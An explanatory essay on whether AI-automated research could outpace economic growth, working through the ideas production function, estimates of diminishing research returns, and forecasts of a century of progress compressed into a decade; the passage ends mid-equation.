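# Automated research, diminishing returns and economic growth

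## What is being compared: research, technology and GDP

Economists trace most of the long-run rise in living standards to new ideas, meaning better ways of turning work, machines and materials into things people want. Ideas differ from ordinary goods because any number of people can use the same one. As Jones points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2024), a firm with a thousand workers needs a thousand computers, but a single invention such as electricity can make all the workers more productive. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Research in firms, universities and public laboratories supplied many of the ideas behind that growth, and people did nearly all of that research.

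Artificial intelligence (AI) may do most of this research instead, and economists disagree about what would follow. Technology might advance much faster than the economy grows, the two might speed up together, or neither might change much. The answer depends on how quickly research gets harder as knowledge accumulates, what still limits research once AI makes thinking abundant, and how much a technical advance adds to the output that statisticians measure. It also depends on the meaning of "research progress", which covers several quantities that have grown at very different rates for as long as anyone has measured them.

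### Four meanings of research progress

Research effort is the amount of work that people and machines put into research, adjusted for their productivity. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured it for the United States in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) by dividing national spending on research, software and other creative work by the average earnings of college-educated men. The result is roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired, even if laboratories spent some of it on equipment. By this measure, American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year.

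Research output is the direct product of research, such as findings, proofs, designs, papers and software changes. It has no natural unit, so economists often count patents, although this gives a patent on a trivial improvement the same weight as one on the transistor. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* uses a 45-year panel of American firms and finds that patents per unit of research input rose on average. US productivity growth stayed relatively flat over the same period. Research output can therefore grow quickly without the economy doing so.

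People also use "progress" for improvements in the technology of a single field. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which Bloom and colleagues convert to growth of 35% a year. AI has improved faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

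Economy-wide productivity grows much more slowly. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it rose by about 1.5% a year in the United States over the same decades in which research effort grew by 4.3% a year and chip density by 35%. An AI system that writes ten times as many papers as a university department has raised research output, but measuring how far it has raised the productivity of hospitals, farms and building sites requires separate evidence.

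### GDP, productivity and substitution

Measured GDP is the official, inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services a country produces. A loaf that a bakery sells to a family counts at its price, but if the family bakes its own, only the ingredients it buys count. If the price of bread doubles and the bakery sells the same number of loaves, statisticians remove the price increase and record no growth.

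Suppose that the bakery's output of bread rises by 6% in a year. It may have hired more bakers. It may have bought more ovens for the bakers it already had, which economists call capital deepening: growth in capital (machines, buildings, computers) per worker. Or the bakers may have found a better way to schedule the dough, so that the same people with the same ovens turn out more bread. Gains of this last kind make up total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. The usual accounting, which Robert Solow introduced in 1957, adds the parts up:

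growth of output = growth of TFP + a × growth of capital + (1 − a) × growth of labour

Here 1 − a is the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, and a is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. If the labour share is 0.6, a is 0.4, so a bakery that keeps its staff and adds 10% more ovens should produce 4% more bread. If it produces 6% more, TFP has grown by the remaining 2%.

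Because TFP is calculated as a remainder, it includes more than technology. Jones attributes 1.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth in US GDP per person since the 1950s to TFP, 0.5 to education and skills, and 0.2 to a larger share of the population working. He assigns 0.3 of the 1.3 points to better use of talent. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952 and received one private-sector job offer, as a legal secretary. When law firms began to hire such graduates as lawyers, measured TFP rose without any new invention. TFP remains the standard economy-wide proxy for technology because no better one exists for long periods.

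The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, matters for almost every later disagreement. It is the percentage by which a producer who minimizes costs changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A cook who readily switches from butter to margarine when butter becomes more expensive has a high elasticity. A bicycle maker cannot replace wheels with frames at any price, so the elasticity is zero.

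When the elasticity is below 1, scarce labour limits output however many machines are added. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and two inputs that count equally, machines K and labour L, output is 2KL/(K + L). One unit of each gives an output of 1. Ten units of machines with the same labour give about 1.8, and no number of machines raises output above 2. With an elasticity of exactly 1, output is the square root of K × L, so ten units of machines give about 3.2 and output has no upper limit. Above 1, machines can eventually sustain growth by themselves.

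*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) takes today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the economy as a whole to be no greater than 1. Capital accumulates as output grows and labour does not, so in its account sustained growth has needed labour-augmenting technology, which lets each worker do the work of more than one. In rich countries, this technology has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

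### The ideas production function

Growth models connect research to technology through an ideas production function, an equation for how research effort raises the level of technology. Many models that followed Paul Romer's 1990 model use a simple version, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. A constant number of researchers then produces a constant growth rate, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles that rate.

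Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the history of industrial countries does not fit. Research effort had grown enormously and growth rates had not followed. He changed the equation so that research can become harder as technology advances. In the notation that Cunningham and colleagues also use, with R for research effort, the result is:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, an index that one can set to 1 today, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises in a year. A constant multiplier, which depends only on the units, drops out. The exponents λ and 1 − β are elasticities in the plain sense of the word: the percentage change in the result when one input rises by 1% and the other stays fixed. (The elasticity of substitution is a different thing, since it concerns the ratio between two inputs.)

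It helps to divide both sides by A, which turns the left side into the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. Economists call this kind of diminishing returns "fishing out", after a pond in which the easy fish go first. With β = 3.1, a 10% rise in A means that researchers need 34% more effort to keep technology growing at the same rate, and a doubling of A means that they need 8.6 times as much. An opposite force is at work too, since old knowledge helps people to find new knowledge: calculus and the microscope made later discoveries easier. β is the net effect of both.

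λ measures how much faster progress goes when more research happens at the same time. If two companies race to develop the same drug, the second success adds little, and economists say that the researchers are "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.75, a doubling of effort raises the pace of progress by 68% and not by 100%.

Bloom and colleagues nevertheless set λ to 1 in their main results, because their measure of effort already gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less, and because they see no consensus on the right value. They also suspect that λ differs between the short and the long run, since a laboratory that doubles its research within a year will duplicate more work than one that does so over decades. This is relevant here because AI could expand research effort far more abruptly than universities ever did.

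Other authors write the same equation differently. Many growth economists use φ = 1 − β as the exponent on A, so a β of 3.1 becomes a φ of −2.1. Writers on AI often use r = λ/β, which is 0.32 when β = 3.1 and λ = 1. Research responds well to effort when r is high but poorly when β is high, so readers who move between papers can easily take a claim to mean its opposite.

When research effort is constant, β determines how technology's growth rate changes over time. If β is above zero, technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If β is zero, the growth rate holds steady, as in Romer's model. If β is below zero, each advance makes the next so much easier that growth speeds up without additional effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that evidence from traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, implies that β is well above zero.

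In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy imagines technology as a staircase on which each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before. If the number of inventors doubles every century, civilisation climbs one step per century indefinitely. If the number doubles every fifty years, civilisation climbs two steps per century. If the number stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the last. Steady progress here, as in the equation, depends on growth in the number of inventors offsetting the rising difficulty of each step.

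Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Laboratories can therefore produce more patents per dollar every year even when β is high, as long as each patent adds a smaller percentage to productivity.

### Balanced growth

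On a balanced growth path, technology, capital and output all grow at constant rates, which follow from the two equations above.

Start with technology. Its growth rate equals R^λ / A^β, and for this to stay constant the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting them equal gives:

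growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

Now turn to output. If people invest a steady fraction of what they produce, capital ends up growing at the same rate as output. Put that rate into the growth-accounting equation in place of the growth of capital, subtract the growth of labour from both sides, and collect terms. With a steady share of the population in work, what remains is:

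growth of output per person = growth of technology / labour share

If research effort grows by 4% a year, with λ = 1, β = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, technology grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3% a year. Output per person grows by 1.3/0.6, or about 2.2% a year. The additional 0.9 percentage points come from capital deepening. Better technology raises output, some of that output is invested in more machines, and the machines raise output further.

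Dividing by the labour share is correct only if A stands for plain TFP. If β had been estimated from data on labour-augmenting technology, A would already include capital deepening, and output per person would grow at the same rate as A. The value 3.1 is the estimate for the whole US economy in the published version of Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), which is ambiguous about which kind of technology A measures. One of its theoretical equations treats A as labour-augmenting.

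*Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes the data series as the official figures for TFP in private business, with the contribution of research and other intellectual property added back. It mentions no conversion to labour-augmenting units, so β refers to plain TFP and the division is right. In labour-augmenting units, the same evidence would give a β of about 1.9, and output per person would again grow by about 2.2%.

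The same problem arises in Jones's accounting, where TFP also contributes 1.3 points. He measures capital relative to output and finds that this ratio contributed nothing to growth, so his TFP figure already includes the capital deepening caused by technology. Without that capital deepening, the figure would be nearer 0.8%. The worked example therefore matches the actual 2% growth of US incomes partly by luck. All growth in the example comes from research, while in Jones's figures about a third of actual growth came from schooling and from more people in work.

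According to Jones, American research employment grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1% from 2002 to 2014. Dividing these rates by 3.1 gives predicted TFP growth of 1.0% and then 0.7% a year. Measured TFP in private business grew by 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6% from 2003 to 2022. The predicted and measured rates are close and both fell, but this is a rough check because the periods differ, American firms also use ideas from abroad, and there are only two observations.

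Economists call a model of this kind semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on something outside it. In Jones's 1995 model, that rate depends partly on population growth. A country cannot keep raising the share of its people who do research forever, and once that share stops rising, the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the 2% growth rate of American incomes, and that only this part would last. Machines that do research would make growth less dependent on population, since factories can build them much faster than populations grow.

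### How technology could outpace GDP

In the worked example, research effort grows by 4% a year, output per person by 2.2% and TFP by 1.3%. Even in ordinary times, then, research effort grows faster than output per person, which in turn grows faster than TFP. This order would stay the same if research sped up. If machines made effort grow by 40% a year and the economy settled on a new balanced path, output per person would grow by about 22% a year and TFP by about 13%.

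The result holds even without balanced growth. By the accounting equation, output per worker grows at the rate of TFP growth plus a contribution from capital deepening, so it can grow more slowly than TFP only if capital per worker shrinks. Anyone who expects technology to grow much faster than GDP while people keep working and investing much as before must be using "technology" to mean something other than the TFP that statisticians record in the same year.

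Four things can produce such a gap. The first is delay, because research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many later years. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) makes this point to criticize estimates that compare each year's researchers with the same year's growth. Second, progress can be uneven across sectors, so that chips improve by 35% a year while the industries where people spend most of their money hardly change. Third, GDP can miss gains, as when a free map on a phone replaces a printed one and GDP records only the lost sale. Fourth, some research, such as a proof in pure mathematics or a better estimate of a galaxy's age, can be a real advance without changing anything that people produce or buy.

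## How quickly research gets harder

A large increase in research effort can keep technology growing quickly for decades if research gets harder slowly, but it produces only a short burst of growth if research gets harder fast. Economists have had to estimate how quickly research gets harder from data on human researchers, and the best-known estimates come from Bloom and colleagues.

### Research productivity since the 1930s

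Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If a hundred researchers once raised wheat yields by 2% a year and the same improvement now takes four hundred, research productivity has fallen by three quarters. For the US economy as a whole, they divide average TFP growth in each decade by research effort.

By this measure, American research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 5.1% a year. Most of the fall reflects a 23-fold rise in research effort, while slower TFP growth accounts for a factor of less than 2. Most of the decline would therefore remain even if the recent slowdown in TFP growth proved temporary. Research productivity did rise slightly in the 1990s, because TFP growth recovered by more than effort rose.

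National totals could still mislead. If a country has ten times as many researchers as before but also ten times as many products, each product has as many researchers as before and could improve as steadily as it used to. Several economists made this argument in the late 1990s to defend models in which research productivity stays constant. Studies of single products can test it, but they have the opposite weakness, because steam power, electric power and semiconductors might each run out of improvements while new inventions kept the whole economy growing. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied both single products and the whole economy, and found that research productivity fell in both.

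Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density. They calculate that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields, and at a similar rate for research that reduces deaths from cancer and heart disease. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the companies sampled from Compustat, a database of company accounts, and by about 10% a year on average. Results varied widely between companies, and Bloom and colleagues consider these data poorer than those for the individual technologies.

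Bloom and colleagues examined many technologies and kept those for which they could match a series on research effort to a series on progress, as they explain in a passage quoted in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). They wanted to include the price of light, which has fallen for as long as records exist, but electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and they did not know how to add up the research behind them. This method favours technologies with clear boundaries and long records, which may have used up more of their easy improvements than younger ones. The figures for companies and for the whole economy are less affected by this bias, and they show declines at least as steep as those for crops.

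One reason for the decline may be that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Bloom and colleagues point to earlier work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors' age at first patent and the size of their teams were both rising.

### Why β is 3.1 for the economy and 0.2 for chips

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, by 6.8% a year against 5.1%. Yet β is lower for chips, at about 0.2 compared with 3.1 for the economy, because chip technology has advanced much further. β measures how much harder research gets for a given amount of technological progress.

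If λ is 1, research productivity is proportional to 1/A^β, so it falls at β times the growth rate of technology. Rearranged, this gives:

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology

For chips, 6.8 divided by 35 is about 0.2. For the economy, 5.1 divided by 1.5 is 3.4, a little above the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues published. Erdil and colleagues compare effort growth of 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014 with TFP growth of 1.41%, which implies a β of about 3.7. The estimate for the economy therefore ranges from about 3 to 4, depending on the period and method.

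With β = 0.2, each doubling of chip density requires 15% more researchers than the last. Density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, which multiplied the number of researchers required by about 18. With β = 3.1, each doubling of TFP requires 8.6 times as much research effort as the last. TFP rose only about 2.5-fold from 1948 to 2014, so the economy needed a similar expansion of research for far less measured progress.

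The size of β also depends on what A measures. Doubling the number of transistors in a computer does not double its value to a hospital. If the economic value of chips had grown by 3.5% a year while their density grew by 35%, the same researchers and discoveries would give a β of 1.9 rather than 0.2. Erdil and colleagues warn that it is often unclear whether a series, its logarithm or its exponential is the right measure of technology. Using the β of 0.2 from chip density in a model of GDP therefore mixes two different measures of technology.

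Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on Bloom and colleagues' working paper, questions why proportional growth should be the benchmark for "harder". A rise in A from 100 to 101 is a gain of 1%, while a rise from 200 to 201 is a gain of only 0.5%, so researchers might be adding as much as ever while the percentage shrinks. The ideas production function provides a test, because with λ = 1 each researcher adds an amount proportional to A^(1−β). For chips, where β = 0.2, a doubling of A raises this amount by 74%, so the objection holds: each researcher adds more transistors than their predecessors did. For the economy, where β = 3.1, a doubling of A cuts the amount by a factor of more than 4, so research has become harder by either standard.

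### Estimates for software

AI researchers work mostly on software, and two sets of estimates cover it. The more detailed set comes from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. Erdil and colleagues measured its progress by how much less computing it needs to play equally well. They inferred this from Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players, counting a gain of about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

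Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4 for r, the ratio λ/β. This shortcut is valid only if the technology has settled into steady growth. A young program can improve quickly for years because easy changes remain, and using the shortcut then means attributing those gains to the growth in testing. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements, they found β = 0.48, λ = 0.39 and r = 0.83. With those values, 23% growth in testing would sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency.

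The fit has weaknesses that Erdil and colleagues acknowledge. Developers may test more when the program looks ready to improve, which would make testing appear more effective than it is. The program also improved sharply in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, so Erdil and colleagues had to use a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps. Their measure of effort counts tests but not the people who think of the changes. The λ of 0.39 therefore describes the effect of running more tests, and adding more or better programmers might have a different effect.

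Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of authors who published on each subject. They had only one figure for progress in each, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision, so they combined it with broad assumptions about plausible values. The table gives their results beside the others. Standard errors follow the ± sign, and the ranges in the last column have a 90% probability under the model.

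| Field | Measure of effort | β | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, Bloom and colleagues | Spending divided by wages | 3.1 | 1 (assumed) | 0.32 |
| US economy, Erdil and colleagues | Same data | 5.4 ± 2.5 | 1.3 ± 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Computer chips, Bloom and colleagues | Number of researchers | 0.2 | 1 (assumed) | 5 |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 0.99 | 1.4 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
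| Learning by trial and error | Authors | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Logic-problem solvers | Authors | 0.65 | 2.1 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

The values in the middle columns of the last four rows are not very reliable, because Erdil and colleagues started from a median of 1 for both β and λ, and a single observation could not move either very far. Their values of λ above 1 would mean that researchers working in parallel help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. That is possible, but it is more likely that the number of people publishing papers is a poor measure of the effort that went into the software.

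For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. They take the efficiency of training algorithms to have tripled each year, and assume that research effort also tripled, since AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Both figures are uncertain. The estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, for all stages of training together. If effort still tripled, r would be 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Arguments that AI research could accelerate by itself often depend on whether r exceeds 1, and this range includes values both above and below 1.

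The estimate of r depends just as much on what counts as research effort. If only the staff of AI companies counts, and it doubles each year, r is 1.6. If half of research spending goes on experiments and the computing power for them grows 3.3-fold, r falls to about 1.2, because the same progress took more inputs. Effort may also have started to grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run AI models on internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. They leave this out of their calculation because nobody outside the companies knows what share of spending it represents.

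### Why λ and β are hard to separate

If effort grows by 5% a year and technology by 1.4%, a λ of 1 and a β of 3.6 fit this history as well as a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.8, because the ratio of λ to β is the same. Weak benefits from extra researchers and slowly rising difficulty therefore produce the same steady growth as strong benefits and quickly rising difficulty. We can only tell these cases apart using periods when effort and technology moved differently, and there have been few.

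Erdil and colleagues measured how hard it is to separate the exponents λ and β in the data of Bloom and colleagues. The US series for TFP and research effort have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for this purpose. As a result, the refitted β of 5.4 has a standard error of 2.5. The ratio of the exponents, r, is estimated much more precisely. Among the fits in which λ was positive, the median r was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

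In the same exercise, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, has no effect on TFP. If effort had no effect, a link at least this strong would still appear by chance about 13% of the time. They conclude that anyone who believes that more researchers raised American productivity must do so for reasons outside this dataset.

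Engineers can trace the shrinking of transistors to particular research projects, and the best fit for λ was 1.3, well above zero. A test with three effective observations could easily miss even a strong effect. For chess, where testing and progress moved less closely together, the corresponding figure was 0.4%, so an effect of testing is fairly clear there. The American data are compatible with a β of about 3 or 4, but they would not persuade anyone who already doubted the model.

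The same difficulty is worse in AI research, because staff, experiments and algorithmic progress have all grown two- or threefold each year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress, though they concede that this would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would expect from doubling the researchers, doubling the computing power, and doubling both.

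### A tenfold increase in effort

To see what these numbers imply for automated research, suppose that technology has been growing by 1% a year, and that research effort then jumps tenfold and stays there for ten years. In this example, λ and the initial level of technology both equal 1.

Dividing both sides of the ideas production function by A^(1−β) leaves effort alone on the right, and the left side becomes the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. So when effort is constant, A^β rises in a straight line. Before the jump it was rising by β × 0.01 a year. Ten times the effort makes it rise ten times as fast, and after t years:

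A^β = 1 + β · 0.01 · 10 · t

With β = 3.1 and t = 10, the right side is 4.1, so A is about 1.58. At a steady 1% a year, technology would have taken 46 years to reach that level. The growth rate at any point is 10% divided by A^β, which gives the following figures.

| β | Growth at the jump | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years of normal progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
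| 3.1 | 10% | 7.6% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 46 |
| 1 | 10% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 69 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 9.8% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 91 |

In every row the growth rate rises tenfold at once and then falls, because research effort has stopped growing while research keeps getting harder. Growth returns to 1% after 29 years with β = 3.1 and after 90 years with β = 1. The level of technology does not fall, but an economy whose research effort had kept growing by 3.1% a year, without any jump, would reach the same level after about 117 years and then exceed it.

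The chip industry has a β of 0.2, as in the last row, but chips have been improving by 35% a year rather than 1%, so they reach harder problems much sooner than that row implies. The number of years of normal progress gained from extra effort depends on β times the initial growth rate, which is the rate at which effort must grow to keep progress steady. That rate is 3.1% a year for the economy and about 7% for chips. Ten times the effort for ten years would therefore give the chip industry about 30 years of its normal progress, compared with 46 years for the economy as a whole.

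### Disputes over the estimates

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* disputes the usual interpretation of these numbers, since American firms obtained more patents per unit of research even as productivity growth stayed flat. On this reading, research has not become harder, but each idea adds less to growth. This leaves β unchanged, because β concerns percentage growth rather than the number of ideas, but it does change what to expect from automated laboratories. If ideas add less because other firms are slow to adopt them, many of the laboratories' ideas would also go unused for a while, and speeding up adoption would help more than producing more ideas. Faster adoption would not help either if the reason is that the valuable discoveries have already been made.

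Another objection is that research productivity can fall even when problems get no harder, because a growing profession may have to recruit less able people. Dividing research spending by wages corrects for some of this. Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that the correction may not suffice, since the last researcher to join can be less productive than the average one. If average ability had fallen by 1% a year beyond what wages capture, effort would have grown by 4.15% a year instead of 5.15%, and β would be 2.9 instead of 3.7. To explain the whole decline in productivity, ability would have had to fall about 30-fold between 1948 and 2014, which is hard to believe. Even a partial correction matters for AI, however, because all copies of an AI system are equally able. A β that includes declining human ability would therefore understate the potential of automated research.

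TFP also changes for reasons that have little to do with research. It fell in the United States between 1976 and 1983, though the country probably did not lose technology in those years. If better use of talent supplied 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points of annual TFP growth, as Jones estimates, then research contributed less than it appeared to, and a β of 3.1 would become 4.0. The uncertainty is much larger for China. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of Chinese TFP growth after 1978, one of 3.6% a year and the other close to zero. The estimates differ largely because they use different GDP figures.

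Spillovers between fields can bias estimates of β. Chip designers use discoveries from physics, chemistry and optics, but counts of chip researchers leave out the people who made them. If research in those fields grew more slowly than chip research, so did total effort, and β is lower than estimated; if it grew faster, β is higher. If total effort grew at 4.3% a year, the rate for American research as a whole, β for chips would be 0.12 instead of 0.2. Erdil and colleagues note that the choice of whom to count matters most in young fields, where a narrow count of specialists starts near zero and can grow very quickly. For the economy as a whole, most of the uncounted research is done abroad. Bloom and colleagues considered adding it and judged that it would not alter their basic finding.

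Alston and Pardey object that research takes years to affect productivity, but this delay does not change β if research effort grows at a steady rate. A delay of twenty years would shift the whole series without changing its growth rate. The delay does matter when effort jumps suddenly, as in the tenfold example, which assumes that technology responds immediately. With a long delay, much of the 46 years of progress would arrive after the decade had ended.

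### From slow growth to a thousandfold jump

American research effort rose 23-fold over about seventy years. AI could raise it a thousandfold in much less time, which has no precedent in the historical data. β might change as a result, but the uncertainty about λ is at least as serious, because the two exponents stay linked only while research effort grows steadily.

Take three pairs of values with the same ratio, so that the history of the US economy cannot distinguish between them, and apply the earlier formula to a thousandfold jump that lasts ten years:

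| λ | β | Initial growth rate | Years of normal progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1,000% | 185 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 32% | 115 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 5.6% | 47 |

The first row is barely credible, since 112 of the 185 years of progress would come in the first twelve months, before most research projects had finished. Duplication must reduce the benefit of such a sudden expansion, so a lower λ is more plausible. But a lower λ with the same history also means a lower β, so growth declines more slowly. At the end of the decade, growth is still about 3.9% a year in the third row, compared with 3.2% in the first row.

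Even if the estimate of β is correct, β might not stay constant. In the first row, technology ends the decade at 6.4 times its initial level, far outside the 2.5-fold range from which the estimates come. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar warning about AI. Their method of dividing growth rates works while progress is steady, but they do not expect it to hold if automated research makes progress unsteady. In the theoretical model of Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, knowledge also goes out of date, and if diminishing returns are strong enough, the economy can swing between periods of high and low innovation instead of slowing smoothly. They describe the values that produce these swings as a stress test and do not claim that any real economy has them.

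Bloom and colleagues provide some reason to expect β to carry over to automated research. They suggest that research productivity fell so quickly in semiconductors because research effort there rose so sharply. If so, difficulty depends on how much researchers have already discovered, not on time, and machines that worked through the same problems faster would meet the same obstacles sooner.

Some of the difficulty may be specific to people, though. If inventors reach their first patent later because they have more to learn, human research gets harder as knowledge grows, even when the next discovery is no more obscure than the last. A trained AI system can be copied with everything it has learned, without repeating the training, so β could be lower for machines. But copying could also reduce λ, because a thousand copies of one system may all try the same idea first.

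## The view that research will run far ahead of the economy

Some researchers expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in about ten years, while factories, laws and daily life change more slowly at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make this case in the most detail in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. To illustrate this speed, they imagine everything invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, astronauts land on the Moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

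Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a related forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, and calls the result the "compressed 21st century". He argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and that a large population of very able AI researchers could make such discoveries perhaps ten times as often. MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, name drug development as a field where slow experiments would hold AI back. Their forecast covers technology as a whole and uses the ideas production function, so it is possible to redo the calculation.

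### How fast AI research effort grows

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use a figure of 4%. They measure AI research effort by the number of people working remotely who could contribute as much as all the AI systems doing research. They estimate that, on the trends of early 2025, this effort grows at least 25-fold a year.

The 25 is the product of two numbers. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the same chips can run ten times as many copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main evidence for the tenfold fall is the drop in prices. In late 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold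 drop. They also argue from trends in training. Each year, developers use 4.5 times as much computing power for their largest training runs, and better algorithms make that power go three times as far, so effective computing power for training grows more than tenfold. They assume that each doubling of this total roughly halves the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability.

Cunningham and colleagues use 2026 figures in which the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which supports the first number. They too put progress in training algorithms at about threefold a year, though with wide uncertainty.

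The step from more efficient training to more efficient running is weaker. A language model half the size would normally also train on half as much data, so training it would take a quarter of the computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out this reasoning in a note. It implies that training must become four times more efficient to halve the computing power needed to run a model. A tenfold gain in training efficiency then makes models only about 3.2 times more efficient to run, and AI research effort grows 8-fold a year, or 10-fold with the newer figure for chips. The fall in price is better evidence for a tenfold gain in running efficiency, but part of it comes from cheaper chips, which are already included in the growth in computing power. Anything from 8-fold to 33-fold a year seems defensible, with 25-fold towards the upper end.

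MacAskill and Moorhouse describe 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort as 600 times faster than the growth in human effort, because 2,400% is 600 times 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since AI research effort would double every two and a half months and human effort every eighteen years.

While AI does only a small share of research, even rapid growth in AI effort adds little to total research effort. If AI does 1% as much research as people do and its effort grows 25-fold a year, it catches up in about 17 months, and the total barely changes until the last few of those months. At that point each contributes one unit, for a total of 2. A year later people contribute 1.04 and AI contributes 25, so the total has grown 13-fold, and in the following year it grows 24-fold. From then on, the total grows almost as fast as AI effort. So slow growth in technology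 today is not evidence against the view.

It does matter whether AI will reach that point of equality, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity. They think it is likely within two decades and possible in well under one. They note that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did little better than guessing on a set of doctoral-level science questions, and that the best models outscored experts on the same questions 18 months later. In the current web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they add that such tests leave out long projects and knowledge that is hard to write down, and that the returns from larger training runs may be shrinking. More recently, Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But he has failed to automate his own job and considers current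 systems far from able to do all human work.

### A century of research in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that ten times the research effort brings less than ten times the progress. They use the same ideas production function as the previous sections, with λ = 0.75 to allow for duplicated work. Fitting the same history with a lower λ gives a lower β, so they use β = 2.4 instead of Bloom and colleagues' main estimate of 3.1. Technology initially grows by 1.25% a year, and a "century" of progress means a hundred years of growth at that rate, which raises A about 3.5-fold.

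They calculate that this would take a 600-fold rise in research effort over the decade. Technology has to grow ten times as fast as usual. With λ = 0.75, that immediately requires 21.5 times the usual effort, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10. Research then keeps getting harder, so effort must grow by a further 40% a year to maintain that pace. After ten years, effort reaches about 620 times its starting level.

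This path puts a large part of the increase on the first day. If effort instead rises smoothly, most of it arrives in the last few years and has less time to produce anything. For a smooth rise at a continuous rate k, the ideas production function gives:

A^β = 1 + β · g · (R^λ − 1) / (λ · k)

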